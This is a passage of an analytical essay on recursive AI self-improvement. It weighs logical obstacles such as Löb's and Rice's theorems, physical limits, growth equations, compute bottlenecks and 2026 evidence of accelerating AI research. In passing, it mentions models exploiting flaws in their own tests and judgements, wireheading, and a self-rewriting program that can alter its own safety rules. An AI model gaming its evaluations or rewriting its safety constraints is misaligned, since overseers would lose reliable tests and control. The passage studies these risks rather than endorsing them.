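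Yampolskiy also argues that a system that models itself completely needs all its memory for the model, which leaves none for the results. Any memory it gains becomes part of the system, so the model must include that too, and so on without end.

This regress assumes that a self-description has to be a full-size copy of the system. Kleene's second recursion theorem, published by the logician Stephen Kleene in 1938, shows how to avoid that. For any computable procedure that turns programs into other programs and always finishes, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. In practice, a programmer can write a program as if it had access to its own source code. The method is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

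Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints the whole instruction, including the quoted part. Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine works the same way. The machine follows a blueprint to build a new machine and copies the blueprint without interpreting it, so that the new machine has one too.

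Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. Without the limit, a simulation might never end. They prove that such a program can reach every possible source code in a finite number of rewrites, which can change even the code that does the rewriting. But in the proof, the program goes through all possible texts in order and accepts each one. The program can therefore reach a better version if one exists, but the proof gives no practical way to find or recognise it.

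Their result also bears on Yampolskiy's question about whether some code must stay fixed. In their model, a program can rewrite any safety rule in its own source code, so only something outside the program, such as the hardware or the people running it, can guarantee the rule.

Another problem with the memory argument is that a design can be much smaller than the system built from it. Mahoney lists this among the arguments in favour of RSI. By his estimate, people have about 10⁷ bits of genetic information but can learn about 10⁹ bits.

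A program can have a description of itself without understanding it, so part of the Munchausen obstacle remains. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, take up far more space than the text it can read at once. The post *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* describes a program that, as it became smarter, also became more complicated and so harder for itself to understand. The post suggests dividing the gain in intelligence by the gain in complexity, and argues that exponential growth needs a ratio above 1. A system that must become 20 percent more complicated to become 10 percent smarter has a ratio of only 0.5.

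But a system can improve without understanding all of itself. Engineers often improve one part of a large program without knowing the rest, and AI companies train better neural networks without fully understanding how they work. Trial and error can replace much of this understanding if the system can test whether a change is an improvement.

### What Rice's and Löb's theorems rule out

Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as showing that it is impossible to test an arbitrarily chosen program for any non-trivial property, such as being very intelligent. But the theorem covers only properties of a program's complete behaviour, meaning its output for every possible input with no time limit. It does not cover the length of the code, or whether a program passes a given test within ten minutes. If some programs have a property the theorem covers and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide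 for every program whether it has that property, though the answer may still be easy to find for a particular program.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply Rice's theorem to improvement. They assign each program a utility that depends only on its complete behaviour and choose a threshold that some programs reach and others do not. No algorithm can always tell which programs reach it, so any evaluator will be wrong about some programs or leave them undecided.

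Leaving cases undecided is often acceptable. A system such as the Gödel machine, which adopts only rewrites it can prove beneficial, will miss some improvements, but it will not adopt a worse version if its proofs are sound. Similarly, Mahoney grants that although the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops) has no general solution, a proof is possible for many particular programs.

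Yampolskiy states Löb's theorem as the claim that a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. This follows from the theorem, which is more specific. Let T be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let P be any statement in it. If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T also proves P. A system that proved that conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones.

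This is a problem for an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Suppose the agent uses the system T to prove that its actions are safe, and wants to build a successor that does the same. To approve the successor without knowing what it will do, the agent has to prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. It cannot prove this in T if the successor also reasons in T. It may be able to prove it if the successor uses a weaker system, but then the next successor needs a still weaker one, and so on with each generation.

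Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They found partial solutions in which an agent can approve successors that reason much as it does. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and comes to trust its own later judgements. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use. The paper shows that a form of self-trust is possible, but not how to check a real successor.

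Löb's theorem does not prevent a system from proving that a particular rewrite gives the same answers as the old code in fewer steps. It also does not prevent the system from choosing successors by testing, which does not require the system to prove its own soundness.

### Errors that tests miss

Testing cannot provide certainty that a new version is free of errors. Yampolskiy worries that errors too minor to affect performance will go unnoticed and build up over generations, until the software malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious error that the tests miss and no later version repairs, the chance of getting through 100 generations without one is about 37 percent. With a 0.1 percent risk per generation, it is about 90 percent.

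These figures may be too pessimistic, because later versions may be better at finding old bugs, and a system that keeps an archive can return to an earlier version. Whether errors build up depends on how quickly the system introduces and finds them.

Flaws in the tests are more dangerous than ordinary bugs. A bug tends to lower a program's score, but exploiting a flaw in the test raises it, so selection favours programs that do this. Chen, Wang and Qu report that models trained on their own judgements learn to exploit those judgements. In their survey, self-training works where answers are easy to check, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are hard to check. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying to can make their answers worse.

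Yampolskiy also cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who pointed out that a system has no higher part to evaluate its top-level structures. Outside tests can measure the results those structures produce, as a swap test does with improvers. But if the system's abilities keep broadening, the tests have to broaden too, and a system that designs its own tests may build its mistakes into them.

Yampolskiy's other obstacles do less to rule out improvement. In the procrastination paradox, an agent puts off a change forever because making it later always looks just as good, but a penalty for delay would remove the problem. Wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward instead of getting better at its task, is a risk of self-modification but does not show that greater capability is impossible. Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion fails because no known law of physics conserves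 intelligence, and a computer that improves its software uses energy from outside.

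## Physical limits, diminishing returns and the speed of improvement

Even if a system can write a more capable successor, it might reach a limit beyond which it can't improve. The speed of improvement depends on how much each round adds, and it could become very slow long before the system reaches that limit.

### How high the ceilings are

Physics limits how fast any hardware can run software. Yampolskiy cites several studies of these limits, including Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), but doesn't give their numbers. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can pass through at most 4E/h fully distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter has an energy of about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so it can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

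A million AI chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, together perform about 10²¹, which is roughly the scale of the largest clusters today. Lloyd's bound for a single kilogram of matter is about 5 × 10²⁹ times higher. Each chip operation consists of many of the simple steps that Lloyd counts, but counting those steps narrows the gap by only a few factors of ten.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A cluster that kept growing at that rate would match the bound for one kilogram in about 58 years, although nobody knows how to build hardware that comes close to that limit.

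Yampolskiy thinks software may face more serious limits than hardware, because some problems leave no room for improvement. Computer scientists have solved checkers and shown that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no system can play better than the existing solution. Undecidable problems such as the halting problem have no general solution at any level of intelligence. But these limits apply to particular tasks, so a system that cannot improve at checkers can still improve at chemistry.

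He also argues that if P and NP are different, some classes of problems will only ever have approximate solutions, and that better solutions will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. This gets the roles of hardware and ideas almost backwards. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for n items, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item in the same time. A better method that needs 1.3ⁿ steps still takes exponential time, but on a computer that performs a billion steps per second, it handles 100 items in about four minutes, compared with 40 trillion years for the original method.

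The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann, whom Yampolskiy also cites, places human-level intelligence below a fixed level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond what a computer can solve. Wiedermann concludes that future machines will solve the same problems people can, but much faster and more reliably. That would still be an enormous change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions Nick Bostrom's argument that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, a year of thought would take about 32 seconds.

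Yampolskiy concludes that limits to self-improvement exist but that current systems are probably very far below them. A system near those limits would look superintelligent to people, even though it would eventually have to stop improving. This seems right, and limits that high do little to weaken Good's argument.

### Would all self-improving systems converge?

If intelligence has a highest level, several systems might reach it from different starting points. Yampolskiy expects that they would then try to run faster by shrinking their code, until each found the smallest program with that level of ability. In his RSI Convergence Theory, he conjectures that they would therefore all end up with one architecture resembling AIXI.

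The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

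Yampolskiy lists three conditions under which systems may not converge:

- intelligence has no upper limit;
- many programs reach the highest level and have the same algorithmic complexity, so none of them is the smallest;
- the systems are not general intelligences, and each is optimised for a different environment.

Apart from these exceptions, the claim is nearly true by definition. If exactly one smallest program has the greatest possible ability, and every system keeps searching until it finds that program, then every system ends up with the same one. Yampolskiy does not prove that such a program exists or that the systems would find it, and a theorem would have to prove both.

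There are also reasons to doubt that self-improving systems would look for the shortest program, which is often not the fastest. A program that sorts a list by trying every possible order is very short, but it may have to try about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders for a list of 20 items. A system optimizing for speed would choose longer code. A system also could not generally confirm that it had found the shortest program, because no algorithm can compute algorithmic complexity in every case.

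Yampolskiy also suggests that converged systems would recognise one another as the same agent and cooperate without communicating, even across cosmic distances. But a shared architecture isn't enough for this, because AIXI's definition doesn't specify what it is rewarded for, and two copies with different rewards could have incompatible goals.

### How returns affect speed

A simple equation shows how much depends on returns. Let I be a system's intelligence on some scale and t the time in years. Suppose that

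dI/dt = cIᵏ,

where c covers everything outside the system, such as its supply of chips, and k measures how strongly intelligence speeds up further improvement. If I rises by 1 percent, the speed of improvement rises by about k percent. Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to k = 1, provided that each generation takes equally long. Starting from I = 1 with c = 1 per year, the equation gives these values:

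| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | |

With k = 1.5, intelligence passes every finite level before the end of the second year. No real system could do that, so the equation must stop applying eventually, for instance when the system reaches a ceiling or runs short of hardware. But the three systems start with the same intelligence and the same rate of improvement, so the difference between modest growth and an explosion comes entirely from k.

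The case k = 0.5 shows that "diminishing returns" can have two meanings. The system gains 1.25 points in the first year and 1.75 in the second, so its gains grow in absolute terms but shrink as percentages, from 125 percent to 78 percent. The absolute gains shrink only if k is negative. Yampolskiy raised this problem in 2015, when he asked whether an advanced system would improve faster than a new one because it is more capable, or more slowly because the new one still has easy improvements to make. He noted that the answer depends on whether gains are measured in absolute terms or as percentages.

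The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the choice of scale also matters. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the case k = 1 looks like steady, unspectacular progress. But growth that passes every level within two years still does so on a logarithmic scale, which also has no upper limit.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

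Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the returns on reinvested intelligence as the central unsolved question about Good's argument. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. A reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1.

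Yudkowsky also uses k for this factor, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation. With a factor of 0.5, each gain in intelligence leads to another half as large, so the total approaches but never exceeds twice the first gain. With an exponent of 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls over time, but growth never stops.

He describes three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", the multiplication factor is below 1 because useful results require exponentially more work. For example, if 1,000 units of work yield a gain equal to their natural logarithm, about 6.908, reinvesting that gain raises the yield only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth without any single system taking over. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor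 is well above 1 and an AI can reinvest its gains quickly.

Yudkowsky argues for an intelligence explosion on the grounds that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each large step in intelligence. His other argument, that human progress never improved the brain itself, is stronger, because the evidence from evolution concerns natural selection, and improvements might be easier or harder to engineer than to evolve.

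The speed of the loop matters as well as its strength. The Chicago reactor had a factor of 1.0006 and doubled its output only every two minutes, because a small share of its neutrons appeared after a delay. Without delayed neutrons, the same factor would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. An AI that rewrites its own software might likewise grow much faster than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

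John Storrs Hall gives a reason to expect the slower, economic kind of growth. According to Yampolskiy, Hall argues that an AI would do better to earn money through useful work and buy improved hardware or software than to improve itself, because it could not compete with specialists such as Intel. For example, if a year of work on its own code would make an AI 5 percent faster, but a year's earnings would buy chips that made it 30 percent faster, the AI would gain more speed by earning money.

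The argument is convincing for an AI that is a small part of the economy and no better than others at AI research. It weakens once AI research is what the system does best. AI companies also don't have to choose between selling their models' work and using the models in their own research. They do both, and spend the revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues include both feedback loops in their economic model, and each can strengthen the other.

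### Walsh's objection and the harmonic series

Walsh does not deny that machines may surpass people, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway growth. One of his six arguments is that easy improvements come first and later ones are much harder. He writes that an AI might improve itself infinitely many times while its total gain remained bounded.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing gains can still add up to an unlimited total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., whose sum eventually exceeds any number. This shows that diminishing returns don't have to lead to a ceiling, but Walsh says only that they could.

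The example also gives little support for an intelligence explosion, because the series grows extremely slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. If each term is the gain from one day's round of improvement, the system passes 10 after about 34 years and 20 after about 746,000 years. Faster rounds would help only if the speedup were very large. If a system completed rounds 20 times as fast at level 20 as at level 1, and ran at the faster speed from the start, it would still need more than 37,000 years to reach level 20. In the long run, the series grows more slowly than the growth equation predicts for any value of k, even a negative one.

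Yampolskiy also replies that a better system may make more valuable discoveries, so it is "just as possible" that returns will not diminish. This is plausible, but he gives no evidence that the two outcomes are equally likely.

Yampolskiy is more concerned about Walsh's distinction between being good at a task and being good at improving one's ability to do it, which in effect challenges the proportionality thesis. He answers that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research, and would raise its successor's intelligence if that were possible. Because that possibility is still speculative, he calls the distinction probably the strongest of Walsh's objections. He still leans towards a singularity happening, and says he also leaned that way in his 2015 paper.

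### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI research needs people to think of ideas and computers to test them. If AI systems supply unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, progress depends on how well more thinking can substitute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

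In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ. F is research effort, which combines labour and computing power, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and φ measures how existing progress affects later progress. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with A. The exponent of A in the growth equation is φ + λ if labour can readily replace computing power. Otherwise, computing power soon limits research effort and the exponent is only φ. With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, for example, the exponent would be 1.2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

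Whitfill and Wu estimated how strongly companies shifted from staff to computing power as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other. They found 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion possible. They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and such experiments have become more expensive. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without more experiments.

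The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, which implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Their second model depends on that number, so its result is especially sensitive to this assumption.

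### Conditions for self-sustaining growth

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition for self-amplifying progress as a ratio, much like Yudkowsky's multiplication factor. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when the ratio is above 1. The numerator is how much a small gain in AI capability raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing and training. The denominator is how much harder the gain makes further progress. For example, if a gain could raise research productivity by 6 percent, half of that benefit reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 2 percent harder, the ratio is 3 percent divided by 2 percent, or 1.5.

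Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, as the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. If there are no delays and I is measured on the corresponding ordinary scale, his condition is equivalent to k > 1 at a given moment. The condition may not keep holding. If progress becomes 4 percent harder with each gain while the benefit stays the same, the ratio in the example drops to 0.75 and the amplification ends.

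Delay also limits the speed of improvement. With a ratio of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, gains can multiply by at most about 2.25 per year, however many resources a company adds. Companies can amplify one another's progress. If two companies each have a ratio of 0.8 on their own, but an advance at either also contributes 0.4 at the other, the combined ratio is 1.2.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out where AI research stands. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that research effort has had to double for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort, which means raising it by about 15 percent per point.

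They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on Anthropic employees' reports that AI made them four times as productive after the index rose 16 points. At 9 percent per point, 4.5 points raise research effort by about 48 percent, roughly half of what the loop needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the employees' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the benefit per point has been increasing. Their result therefore suggests that k was below 1 over this period but does not rule out a higher value soon.

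### What the recent speed-up shows

The independent evaluator METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, but this estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may be slower.

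METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. Once he accounts for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. In one of his models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent.

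A doubling of speed alone is not enough to determine k. In the growth equation, doubling c doubles the speed for any value of k, so more chips or staff could produce the speed-up without any change in the feedback. Even if more capable AI caused the whole speed-up, the implied k would depend on how much capability had risen. It would be 0.5 if capability had quadrupled, 1 if it had doubled, and 1.5 if it had risen by 59 percent. Burtsev likewise concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification.

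If AI caused even part of the speed-up, more capable systems do make AI research faster, so k is above zero. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against an imminent fizzle, though bottlenecks can appear later.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The value of k is meant to indicate whether it does. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. If one extra point on the index reliably raised their output by more than 15 percent, with the same staff and chips, that would be much better evidence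 for k > 1 than a rise in overall speed.
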